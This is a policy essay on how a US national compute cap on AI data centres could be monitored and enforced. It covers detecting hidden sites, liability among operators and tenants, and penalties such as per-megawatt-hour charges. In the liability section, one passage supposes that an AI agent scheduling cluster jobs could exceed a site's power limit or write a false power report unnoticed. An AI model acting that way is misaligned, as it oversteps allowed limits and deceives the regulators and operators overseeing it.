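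One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW implied by the water flow in a permit. If the cooling overhead were 1.1, the computers could use about 191 MW and the whole building about 230 MW.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For the example site, whose computers use 83 MW, an estimate that close would be between 59 and 116 MW. Estimates this rough could show that a supposed warehouse was a large data centre, but not that a site had exceeded a 100 MW limit by 10 MW.

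The true error may be somewhat larger than stated, because Epoch AI checks the model against some of the same data it used to adjust it. The error can also be much larger if researchers mistake one type of cooling for another. At a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, they took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1,500 MW, which was implausible for the building's size. Comparing several sources helps. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

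On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That figure can't be read as the chance of finding a hidden site, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, most of whose owners have announced them, and says it could be missing many below 100 MW. But Epoch AI works from public sources, whereas a federal regulator could demand utility and permit files.

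### The turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced in June 2024 that it was building a supercomputer called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. It used gas turbines for much of the power. The site was no secret, but the public didn't know how much generating equipment was there.

On 31 March 2025, a photographer working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, took pictures of an xAI data centre from a plane. SouthWings, which arranges flights for conservationists, provided the flight. The pictures showed 35 turbines, more than xAI had included in its permit applications, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. A coalition of local and environmental groups gave this information to the Shelby County Health Department in April.

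The mayor of Memphis said only 15 turbines were in use at xAI's data centre there. Thermal images showed 33 giving off heat, according to Guardian reporting cited by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. All 35 turbines at the site could produce up to 421 MW, or about 12 MW each, according to *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (De Chant, 2025). The 18 hot turbines the mayor left out could therefore have supplied more than 200 MW, enough for well over 100,000 H100-class accelerators. The images couldn't show each turbine's output, so the true total may have been lower.

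At that point the county had permitted none of the turbines. County officials said the turbines didn't need permits, despite a longstanding EPA policy requiring them, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Willison quotes the argument that rules exempt temporary equipment for up to 364 days. The Law Center said it would sue under the Clean Air Act on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. On 2 July 2025, before any court had ruled, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

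Heat images from the day before had shown 24 turbines still on site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. xAI later removed the ones without permits, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from 19 October.

xAI then did much the same thing a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed turbines for its second Colossus site. The EPA clarified on 15 January 2026 that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, heat images showed at least 15 still running, and the EPA referred questions about them to the state, according to DroneXL (2026). On 10 March Mississippi's environmental regulator issued a permit for 41 turbines, the NAACP (2026) reported. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, gave formal notice of a lawsuit. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse argued that the EPA had a legal duty to act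 if the state did not, but the agency had taken no action when the senator's committee published *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.

One flight was enough to count the turbines at xAI's site, but it took place nine months after xAI announced the site, and the permit came three months later. An operator could have completed three 100-day training runs in that year. A regulator enforcing the cap would need the authority to order its own flights and a duty to act on photographs from outsiders, perhaps within ten days.

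### Tracing chips and transformers

Sales records can reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the leading AI chips that Epoch AI hasn't linked to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for worldwide. A million H100-class chips would fill about 17 sites the size of the 100 MW example.

A study by the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Its median estimate was 140,000, enough for more than two of the example sites. A domestic evader wouldn't even have to get chips across a border, so a cap would need a register that records every resale as well as the first sale.

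Chips are easier to move secretly than the equipment that supports them. A 100 MW site connected to the grid needs at least one large transformer, and buyers have often waited two years or more for one. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to find hidden data centres, because they contain many specialised components. If makers of large transformers, chillers and generators reported each delivery address, the regulator could compare the addresses with its list of declared sites. A developer might avoid this check by taking over a closed factory or a cryptocurrency mine that already has the electrical equipment.

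### Whistleblowers

Someone who works at a hidden site can reveal things that photographs don't show, such as who owns the chips and what they are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that investigators could start using human sources in less than a year, sooner than they could use many technical methods.

How quickly a tip arrives depends on how many people know about the site and how likely each is to report it. Suppose 50 people know that a site is illegal and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it during a 100-day training run is about 81%. With ten such people, the chance is 28%. With 50 people who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any month, the chance is 15%.

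Nobody knows the real monthly figure, but Congress could raise it. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and a cap regulator could do the same. The statute should also cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stops a worker from reporting a breach.

A data centre can run with a few dozen staff, most of whom may not know whether their employer has declared it. A public list of declared sites would let workers check the address. The electricians, drivers and builders who set up a site far outnumber the people who run it, so a tip may be most likely before it opens.

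### How likely is a hidden site to be found?

Published estimates mostly concern the share of chips investigators could locate, not the chance of finding a particular site within a given time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under a joint agreement, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The estimate assumes that investigators can use customer records from chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and that China does all it can to cheat. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the same plan, say about 99% of the relevant computing is in large data centres that countries could readily declare.

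Even so, 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips is about 300,000, enough for five of the example sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

Underwater data centres are probably not a domestic regulator's main worry. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain. The paper finds that no single method would reliably detect an underwater site and recommends combining several.

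Combining detection methods helps less if one disguise can defeat several of them. Suppose that in a year satellite images have a 60% chance of exposing a site, utility records 70% and whistleblowers 50%. If the three are independent, the site has a 6% chance of escaping them all (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). But a site that occupies an old factory and generates its own power from gas might evade both satellites and utility records, which would raise its chance of escape to 50%. These percentages are invented, but more data centres are generating their own power, so a regulator should also collect records from gas suppliers.

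### Where to set the threshold

If a developer spreads a training run across many small sites to stay below the reporting threshold, each site is harder to spot, but investigators have more chances to find one. If ten hidden 10 MW sites each have an independent 70% chance of escaping notice for a year, the chance that all ten do is less than 3%. Purchase records from the first site found could then lead to the others. MIRI is a research institute that wants to halt advanced AI development. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* also concludes that a mix of methods would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret, but it assumes that countries have already adopted the strict international controls MIRI proposes.

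A single small site is more likely to escape detection, so the threshold should depend on how much compute such a site could deliver. With the GB200 chips described earlier, a 10 MW site would need about 11 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about five weeks to reach 10^25. Satellite images and tips would therefore give reasonable protection today against a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, but not against one of 10^25. If chips keep improving by 40% a year, in five years a 10 MW site could reach 10^26 FLOP in about nine weeks.

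Requiring data centres to report at 1 MW of computing equipment leaves a sensible margin below the 10 MW that satellites can usually detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one proposal that would monitor anything above 16 H100s, which draw about 27 kW including cooling. Outside observation is nearly useless at that level, so enforcement would depend on tracking every chip from the factory.

AI work could also be hidden inside an ordinary data centre that the regulator already knows about. A 100 MW web-hosting site that used a fifth of its power for AI could run about 11,900 H100-class accelerators without looking any different from outside. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site it has found. It also notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon-designed AI chips.

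The reporting threshold should count all computing equipment, whatever the operator says it is for, because an operator could otherwise escape the rules by calling its work web hosting. A site that does no AI work could be exempt from the cap itself if it files a chip inventory and allows inspectors to check for hidden rooms.

Lowering the threshold would not help find sites that the government keeps secret. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes secret funding to help agencies such as the NSA and CIA acquire AI chips and infrastructure. At the typical cost given by Epoch AI, $30 billion per 1,000 MW, $9 billion would pay for about 300 MW of data centre capacity, though the agencies might rent some capacity instead.

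Congress would have to decide whether a national cap includes these sites. If it does, inspectors with security clearances could give the regulator a single figure for all classified computing, which the regulator would subtract from the 20,000 MW before dividing up the rest. If it doesn't, Congress should set the limit for everyone else low enough to leave room for computing that the regulator will never see.

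## Who would be bound by the cap and liable for a breach?

The operator of a data centre and the companies that control its chips should be jointly liable for any breach of its power limit, even if unintentional. Prosecutors seeking a prison sentence should have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly. No current bill divides responsibility this way. The Senate version of the moratorium bill, S. 4214, bans construction but doesn't name anyone who would be liable for violating the ban.

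### Four companies in one building

Suppose four companies share the 100 MW site. A property investor owns the building, and an operator runs its power and cooling. A cloud company leases most of the halls and fills them with accelerators, which an AI developer rents to train a model. In June the site draws 110 MW against a limit of 100 MW, mostly because the training run pushes the cloud company's halls past their share.

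| Company | What it knows | What it controls | What it gains from an extra 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The size of the building and the rent | The lease | Usually nothing |
| Operator | The power reaching each hall, minute by minute | Breakers, cooling and generators | About $1.1 million a month in fees |
| Cloud company | How many chips are running, and for which customer | The chips' speed and who may use them | About $8.6 million a month in rent on 6,000 accelerators |
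| AI developer | What the chips are computing | The size and timing of the run | A finished model sooner |

The calculations assume that the operator charges $130 a month per kilowatt of IT load and that an accelerator rents for $2 an hour. The developer may not know which building its chips are in.

### Which of them should pay?

If only the operator is liable, the agency deals with one company per site, and that company can cut the power. Operators would then write power limits into their leases. But this operator earns about an eighth of what the cloud company earns from the extra power, and it may hold the site in a separate company with few other assets. A fine large enough to deter the cloud company could bankrupt the operator.

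Making the party that controls the chips liable puts the penalty closer to whoever profits from a breach, and it suits a cap on the chips' combined speed. Under a power limit, though, a site could exceed the cap without any tenant doing anything differently. If hot weather raised the site's PUE (its total power divided by the power its computers use) from 1.2 to 1.3, the same computers would take the total from 100 MW to 108 MW. It can also be hard to say who controls a chip, for example when a cloud company rents out whole machines for a year and leaves all the scheduling to the developer.

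Under joint and several liability, the government can collect the whole penalty from any responsible company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose the June penalty is $10 million, and the meters show the cloud company's halls 8 MW over their share and a web-hosting tenant's hall 2 MW over. The agency could collect the full $10 million from the operator, which could then recover $8 million from the cloud company and $2 million from the web host. If the web host had gone bankrupt, the operator, rather than the government, would lose that $2 million.

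Proposals on AI harm already use this rule. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would apply it when the developer of a model and the company deploying the model both contributed to an injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would allow the rule to be applied among all the parties in a model's value chain.

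The main objection to joint liability is that it can make a company pay for a breach it couldn't prevent. Under the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste, companies spent years suing one another over who had dumped what. Companies sharing a data centre would have less to argue about, because each hall has its own meter. But a landlord that only collects rent has no way to keep the site under its limit. Joint liability for a power cap should therefore cover the operator and every tenant with more than 1 MW of chips. The landlord should be liable only if it knew about the breach or helped to hide it.

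The developer should be liable first for breaching a limit on the size of a training run, because nobody else can count the run's operations. The cloud company should share the penalty if it ignored an obvious sign of a breach, such as a new customer that books 50,000 accelerators for three months and won't say why.

A large developer could avoid the cost of fines for exceeding the cap by making its landlords and cloud suppliers promise to repay them. Under Blackburn's draft, contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. A cap statute should let an operator recover a fine from the tenant that caused it, but not let that tenant pass the cost to anyone else.

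The statute should also make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent isn't responsible for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns the subsidiary. Unless Congress changed that rule for the cap, a company could put each data centre in its own subsidiary and let that subsidiary go bankrupt rather than pay a fine.

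### Adding sites and affiliates together

S. 4214 counts connected sites under common control as one site, however many tenants they have. Two neighbouring 15 MW buildings with one landlord would count as a single 30 MW site, above the bill's 20 MW test, even if rival companies rented them. Five 19 MW buildings in five different counties would each stay below the test, even if one developer linked them all for the same run. The rule is therefore a poor way to limit AI, though it is reasonable for protecting a local substation.

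A cap on a company's total compute would have to add up the compute at distant sites, so it needs a definition of the company. Majority ownership is simple to check, but a developer could avoid it by holding 49% of each of ten companies. A test based on control works better. In 2018 the EPA decided to treat neighbouring plants as under common control if the company running one can dictate the decisions that affect the other plant's compliance with pollution rules. A developer with the exclusive right to use a building's chips would probably meet a similar test even if it owned nothing there.

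Ownership tests would fail more often if Congress adopted a proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, to require AI companies to hold a federal charter to operate. A chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Nearly every leading model would then run on chips owned by another company. The proposal doesn't define an "AI company", so it isn't clear which businesses would have to separate from each other.

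Counting by control could also count the same electricity several times. If the operator, the cloud company and the developer each had to hold allowances for the site's 100 MW, the site would use up 300 MW of a 20,000 MW national cap. Each megawatt should therefore count against only one account, normally that of the company that controls the chips, with the operator's account covering any remainder. Several companies can still be liable if an account holds too few allowances.

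A limit on training should count every operation that went into a model, whoever carried it out. The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The 100 MW site would reach that in about five days. Without a rule that adds up the stages, one affiliate could train a model to 9×10^24 operations and sell it to another affiliate, which would start counting again from zero. The bill would also bar anyone from modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during its pause, but this model would not yet be covered.

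A cap should apply to companies according to the power or chips they control, regardless of their revenue. The FRONTIER Act's duties fall on large developers, defined by thresholds for compute, revenue and spending (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* points out that a two-tier scheme of this kind makes it easy for developers with a lot of money but no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, to avoid the duties.

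Companies will look for arrangements that fall just outside these rules, however carefully Congress drafts them. Banking law punishes this kind of evasion. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money was obtained legally. The superintelligence bill's penalties would similarly cover anyone who attempts to circumvent its bans, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

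### Three wrongs, and how much fault each should require

A company can exceed the cap, fail to report, or report falsely. What the government has to prove about its state of mind could differ for each. The law has four common standards, which the June overrun can illustrate:

- Under strict liability, the government only has to prove what happened. The meter's reading of 110 MW is enough.
- Negligence means a lack of reasonable care. The operator might have had no alarm to warn it that the site was near its limit.
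- Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead. An engineer might have warned that a new hall would take the site over 100 MW, and a manager might have opened it anyway.
- Knowledge means being aware of the breach itself, as a manager would be who watched the reading pass 100 MW and did nothing.

These standards would fit the three wrongs as follows.

| Wrong | For a civil penalty | For a criminal charge |
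|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the cap | Strict liability | Recklessness |
| Failing to report | Strict liability for registered sites, negligence for others | Knowledge |
| Reporting falsely | Negligence | Knowledge |

Strict liability suits overruns because the meter records how much power an operator used, and there is no such record of its intent. If the agency had to prove negligence, it would spend months arguing about what a careful operator would have done while the training run finished. An operator that exceeds its limit by accident can fairly object, but it can avoid most accidental overruns by planning to use 97 MW under a 100 MW limit. The law could also excuse overruns caused by a government order or a faulty official meter.

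The operator of a registered site knows when its report is due, so a missed deadline needs no further proof. Unregistered companies may be honestly unsure whether the rules cover them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, that OpenAI did not report to European regulators, and suggests that doubt about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. Under a negligence standard, an unsure company would have a defence if it had asked the agency and received no answer, but not if it had never asked.

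If liability for every false report required proof that the company knew the report was false, too many companies would escape liability. The lawyer who files a report may not know that an engineer bypassed the meter, and the engineer may never see the report. Some courts have combined what different employees knew to establish what the company knew, but others have refused. A civil penalty for carelessness avoids this problem, provided that companies can correct honest mistakes without paying.

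AI agents make the question of whether liability should require knowledge more pressing, because an agent that schedules jobs across a cluster could take the site over its limit, or write a false power report, without anyone knowing. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute would rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill concerns catastrophic harm, but a cap could include the same clause.

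### Making officers sign

Lying to a federal agency is already a crime under the general false-statement law, which covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully gives the government false information about something that matters, whether or not they are under oath. The difficulty is proving who knew the information was false.

Signed certifications help by putting one person's name on the figures. Under Jayapal's framework, executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A quarterly signature would often come too late to stop a 100-day run, but an executive who must sign in a few weeks has a reason to ask questions before then.

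A signature doesn't prove that the signer knew the truth. A 2002 law requires chief executives of American public companies to certify their companies' financial reports. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under that law, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud, and the jury acquitted him in 2005.

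The acid rain programme's form of certification would suit a shared data centre. The owners and operators of each power plant choose one representative, whose submissions bind them all. The representative must certify that they have asked the people responsible for the data whether it is accurate. At a data centre, an engineer could sign the monthly power figures on behalf of the operator and its tenants, and a senior executive of each company could sign once a quarter for that company's own chips.

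The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further, because it can make managers criminally liable for breaches they knew nothing about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees after inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse. He had left the problem to subordinates, but he was liable because he had the authority to prevent it. An officer can avoid liability by showing that prevention was impossible. The Clean Air Act's criminal provisions explicitly cover responsible corporate officers.

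Tom's Guide reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would hold certain company decision-makers, and individuals with no tie to a company, liable if they recklessly violate it. The Standard adds that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Recklessness is a fairer basis for prison than a job title, but it rewards executives who deliberately avoid hearing about risks. Combining it with Jayapal's certifications would help, because an executive who signs without asking anyone knowingly takes a risk.

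### Breaking the cap and causing harm

Whether a company has breached the cap does not depend on whether it has harmed anyone. If the site ran 10 MW of accelerators above the cap to train a weather model, a penalty would be due even though nobody was harmed. If the developer's agent broke into a hospital's computers during a month when the site drew 80 MW, well under the cap, the hospital might have a claim but the cap regulator would not.

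Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes two bills, introduced a day apart, with different grounds for liability. The AI LEAD Act would make developers pay if their failure to take reasonable care caused an injury. A cap more closely resembles the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would impose a daily fine for deploying an advanced system without going through federal testing, whether or not anyone was harmed.

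The SAFE AI Act draft deals with harm and, according to Hashim and colleagues, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt infrastructure suppliers. That exemption is sensible for harm, because an operator can't test a tenant's model for dangerous behaviour, but in a cap it would excuse the companies that control the power.

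Someone injured by a model might sue its developer and argue that training the model above the legal limit was negligent. Courts generally accept a breach of a statute as evidence of negligence only if the statute was meant to prevent that type of injury. If Congress passed the cap to keep electricity bills down, the breach wouldn't help the plaintiff much. If Congress wants a breach to count in such cases, it should say so in the statute, and should add that staying under the cap doesn't excuse a developer from liability for harm.

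### Suits by citizens and states

The Clean Air Act lets almost anyone sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case in court. Any penalty goes to the Treasury. Congress could add the same right to a cap, so that some enforcement could continue even if a president told the regulator to do nothing. The notice period would have to be shorter. If neighbours noticed a breach on the first day of a 100-day run, a 60-day wait would leave them 40 days to get a court order.

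Plaintiffs in federal court must also show that the breach harms them personally. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court let people sue over a polluted river because they had stopped swimming and fishing there. People who live beside a data centre could make a similar case about noise or exhaust from its turbines. Someone who feared that the site was training a dangerous model would probably fail, because that risk is uncertain and everyone shares it. Citizen suits would therefore work much better for a cap meant to protect communities than for one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

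A competitor might have the best claim, since it loses money if it buys allowances and its rival doesn't. But it might sue mainly to learn about the rival's chips, so judges would have to keep its staff from seeing the rival's inventories.

State attorneys general are a better choice for the safety case. They have investigators, many are elected, and the president can't dismiss them. Jayapal's framework would let them enforce its federal requirements. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that under the AI LEAD Act, the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups could all sue. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

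Fifty attorneys general could interpret the cap in different ways, or settle with a major local employer for a small penalty. To limit this, the law could require a state to notify the federal regulator first and give it perhaps ten days to take over the case. A state settlement shouldn't prevent the regulator from collecting the rest of the penalty.

### Government sites

If the cap didn't bind the government, agencies could exceed it or shield their contractors from it. The Clean Air Act generally makes federal facilities follow the same rules as private ones, but the president may exempt a facility for up to a year at a time if doing so is in the country's paramount interest. A compute cap could allow similar exemptions for military and intelligence sites and require a classified report to Congress on how much power the exempt sites use.

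Congress would have to state clearly that federal agencies can be fined. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that two pollution laws did not clearly waive the federal government's immunity from penalties for past violations. But fining an agency mostly moves public money from one part of the government to another. Ordering the agency to switch equipment off, and publicizing the breach where secrecy allows, would probably be more effective.

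An exemption should cover only the computers that do the exempt work. Otherwise a company could run one defence contract on a small part of its 100 MW site and claim that the whole site was exempt. Private developers who build on federal land should get no exemption.

### Sites abroad

A foreign company's data centre in Ohio would fall under the cap like any other. The cap would cover an American company's data centre in Norway only if Congress said so, because courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States. Congress has overridden that presumption for the sanctions on Iran, and since 2012 American parent companies have been liable when foreign subsidiaries they own or control break those sanctions.

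Counting overseas sites toward a company's limit would be legal but hard to enforce. The regulator couldn't send inspectors or demand a utility's records without the host country's consent, and the host country might want the data centre to grow. The regulator could still require the parent company to report the site's power use and chips, and compare those reports with chip sales and satellite images.

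The common objection is that a cap would send computing overseas. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, argues that banning a data centre leaves the demand for computing in place, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere" and takes its investment and tax revenue with it. Depp was writing about state and local moratoria, which a developer can escape by crossing a state line. Escaping a national cap takes more effort, but the largest AI companies already build abroad.

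How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If the aim is to relieve American power grids, a data centre's move to Norway is a success, though the US loses jobs and tax revenue. If the aim is to prevent dangerous AI, the move could be a failure, because a model trained in Norway can do as much damage as one trained in Ohio, and American inspectors would know less about it.

S. 4214's export ban is meant to answer this objection, but a country could escape the ban only by passing laws comparable to the ones that would end the American moratorium. Besides making AI safe, those laws would have to spread the industry's wealth, let communities reject data centres and guarantee union jobs with apprenticeships. Hardly any country would qualify, so the bill would cut off close allies along with rivals. Other governments could realistically meet a narrower test, such as having a cap and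 letting inspectors check it.

Export controls would slow the move abroad but wouldn't prevent it. Smugglers already get chips into China, Chinese companies make their own, and foreign developers could keep using the accelerators they have. If those developers were less careful than the American companies they overtook, a cap that bound only Americans might even increase the danger.

A lasting answer would need other countries to join. The superintelligence bill would make international agreements an aim of American policy. According to S. 4214's findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. A domestic cap could help American negotiators, who could offer to lower it in return for similar limits elsewhere and show that its meters and inspections already worked.

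## What penalties would deter a breach, and how could they be imposed?

A fine deters a company only if the fine times the chance of having to pay it exceeds the company's gain from the breach. Running 10 MW over a cap for a year could be worth about $99 million, so a fine would have to be about $200 million to deter a company that had an even chance of avoiding it. A few federal penalties could reach that amount, but the reporting fines in current data centre bills could not. An automatic charge for every excess megawatt-hour would probably work better, if the regulator could also have the excess equipment switched off within hours.

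### What a breach is worth

The gain from running 10 MW over the limit for a year, on the assumptions used for the 100 MW site, works out like this:

1. At a PUE of 1.2 and 1.4 kW each, 10 MW runs about 5,950 accelerators.
2. Multiply by the hours in a year: 5,950 × 8,760 = 52 million chip-hours.
3. Multiply by a rent of $2 an hour: about $104 million.
4. Subtract $5 million for electricity at $60 per MWh: about $99 million, before staff and repairs.

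This example assumes the company already owns the chips, as it would if a new cap had forced it to switch them off. If it had to build the extra 10 MW at $30 million per megawatt and wrote off the cost over five years, the gain would fall to about $39 million. Chip rents also change quickly. At $3 an hour, the existing chips would earn about $151 million after electricity costs, so a fine that deters a breach one year may be too small the next.

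An AI developer might value the chips at more than their rent. If releasing a model earlier raised a developer's $20 billion in annual sales by 1%, it would add $200 million in revenue.

A company that breaches the cap is less likely to pay a fine than to get caught, because the government also has to bring a case and win it. If the government has an 80% chance of success at each of the three steps, the company pays only 51% of the time. To outweigh a $99 million gain, the fine has to exceed $110 million if the chance of paying is 90%, $198 million if it is 50%, and $990 million if it is 10%. The chance is probably near 90% for a declared site with a utility meter, and may be near 10% for a hidden site with its own gas turbines. The law should therefore set a much higher fine for a concealed breach than for an open one.

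### How existing and proposed fines compare

FERC may charge up to $1,584,648 per violation per day for breaking most of its electricity rules, according to the *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The same list sets a maximum of $28,618 a day under the part of the Federal Power Act that covers hydropower. The first maximum is about 55 times as high as the second, so the possible fine for breaching a compute cap would depend heavily on which part of the Act Congress attached it to.

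The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the July bill on Homeland Security shutdown orders, has the largest fines of any current AI bill. Companies could pay up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million for each day they defied an emergency order.

The table shows what each rate would cost the company over a full year, and the minimum chance of having to pay that would make a $99 million gain no longer worthwhile. None of these penalties applies to a compute cap today.

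| Penalty | Cost over a year | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4213, careless reporting: $20,000 a day | $7.3 million | Would not deter |
| FERC, hydropower: up to $28,618 a day | $10.4 million | Would not deter |
| S. 5054, knowing reporting violations: up to $100,000 a day | $36.5 million | Would not deter |
| GRID Act, staying on the grid: at least $1 million a day | $365 million | 27% |
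| FERC, most electricity rules: up to $1.58 million a day | $578 million | 17% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation: up to $2 million a day | $730 million | 14% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order: up to $20 million a day | $7.3 billion | 1.4% |

Most of these figures are maximums, and an agency will usually ask for less. The kill switch bill would require the department to consider how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, its past violations, its efforts to comply and whether it reported the violation itself. These factors are sensible, but a company can dispute each of them.

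A daily maximum also doesn't grow with the size of the breach. An operator that ran a site 100 MW over its limit would gain about $990 million a year, so even FERC's highest rate would not deter it. Officials could raise the penalty by counting several violations a day, perhaps one per hall or tenant, but then they would have to defend the count in court.

Export-control law partly solves this problem. The Commerce Department can fine a company up to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The department estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit from the sales. A fine of that size deters a company that thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being fined, though Seagate got five years to pay.

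### A charge for every excess megawatt-hour

Under the acid rain programme, a power plant that emits more sulphur dioxide than its allowances cover owes a penalty for each excess ton. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 a ton in 1990 and linked it to inflation, so it is now more than $4,000. The plant must pay without waiting for the EPA to demand the money. It also loses one of the next year's allowances for each excess ton, so paying the penalty doesn't release it from the cap.

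The charge worked partly because it was far higher than the cost of complying. Allowances mostly sold for $100 to $200 a ton in the 1990s. When the price briefly reached about $1,600 in 2005, the penalty was still higher, having risen to roughly $3,000.

For a compute cap, the equivalent unit is the megawatt-hour. Ten megawatts for a year is 87,600 MWh, so the $99 million gain is about $1,130 per MWh. If Congress set the charge at $2,500 per MWh, the operator would owe $219 million. It would also have to run 10 MW below its normal limit the next year, which would cost it roughly another $99 million. The total would be $318 million, so the operator would expect to lose money on the breach if it thought its chance of having to pay was above about 31%.

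A fixed charge would deter less if companies earned more from each megawatt with newer chips. Congress could instead set the charge at $2,500 or twice the average allowance price, whichever was higher. Companies would bid more for allowances as computing became more profitable, and the penalty would rise with the bids.

A small overrun would carry a small penalty. An operator that went 1 MW over for an hour would owe $2,500, and no one would need to decide whether to be lenient. If the site ran 10 MW over for 30 days, it would owe $18 million, compared with about $8.6 million in rent.

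Taking away a company's future allowances makes up for the harm if the cap exists to protect the grid or the climate. It does less for people who fear the models themselves, because running fewer chips next year doesn't undo a model's training. They would want the regulator to be able to take the model away. The Federal Trade Commission has done something similar in privacy cases. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A cap statute could let a court order the same for a model trained with unlawful compute, or bar use of the model until the company had surrendered enough allowances to cover that compute. Such an order would have to go to the developer.

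### Switching off the excess

Fines don't always stop a violation. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* describes a man who has broadcast on 90.1 FM without a licence since at least 2012, despite penalty orders dating back to 2013. He doesn't dispute the facts of the latest violation but says he can't pay. A wealthy data centre company may ignore fines because it can easily afford them. AI Now Institute's *Oversight*, a guide for local and federal officials, warns that nominal fines don't deter the largest data centres. It cites Phoenix, Arizona, as an example of weak enforcement, because the city asks new data centres for a letter from the utility about their power supply but can't hold them to it once they open. The guide recommends that FERC require procedures for forced curtailment, or making a site use less power.

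The regulator could ask a court for an injunction, but that may take weeks, and the judge may refuse. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a judge could let the Navy keep dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico while it applied for the water pollution permit it lacked, because Congress had not clearly required an immediate halt. A cap statute should explicitly require courts to order a site back under its limit once the meter shows a breach.

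Withholding future permits, the only sanction in S. 4214, is even slower, and an operator with no plans to expand could ignore it indefinitely.

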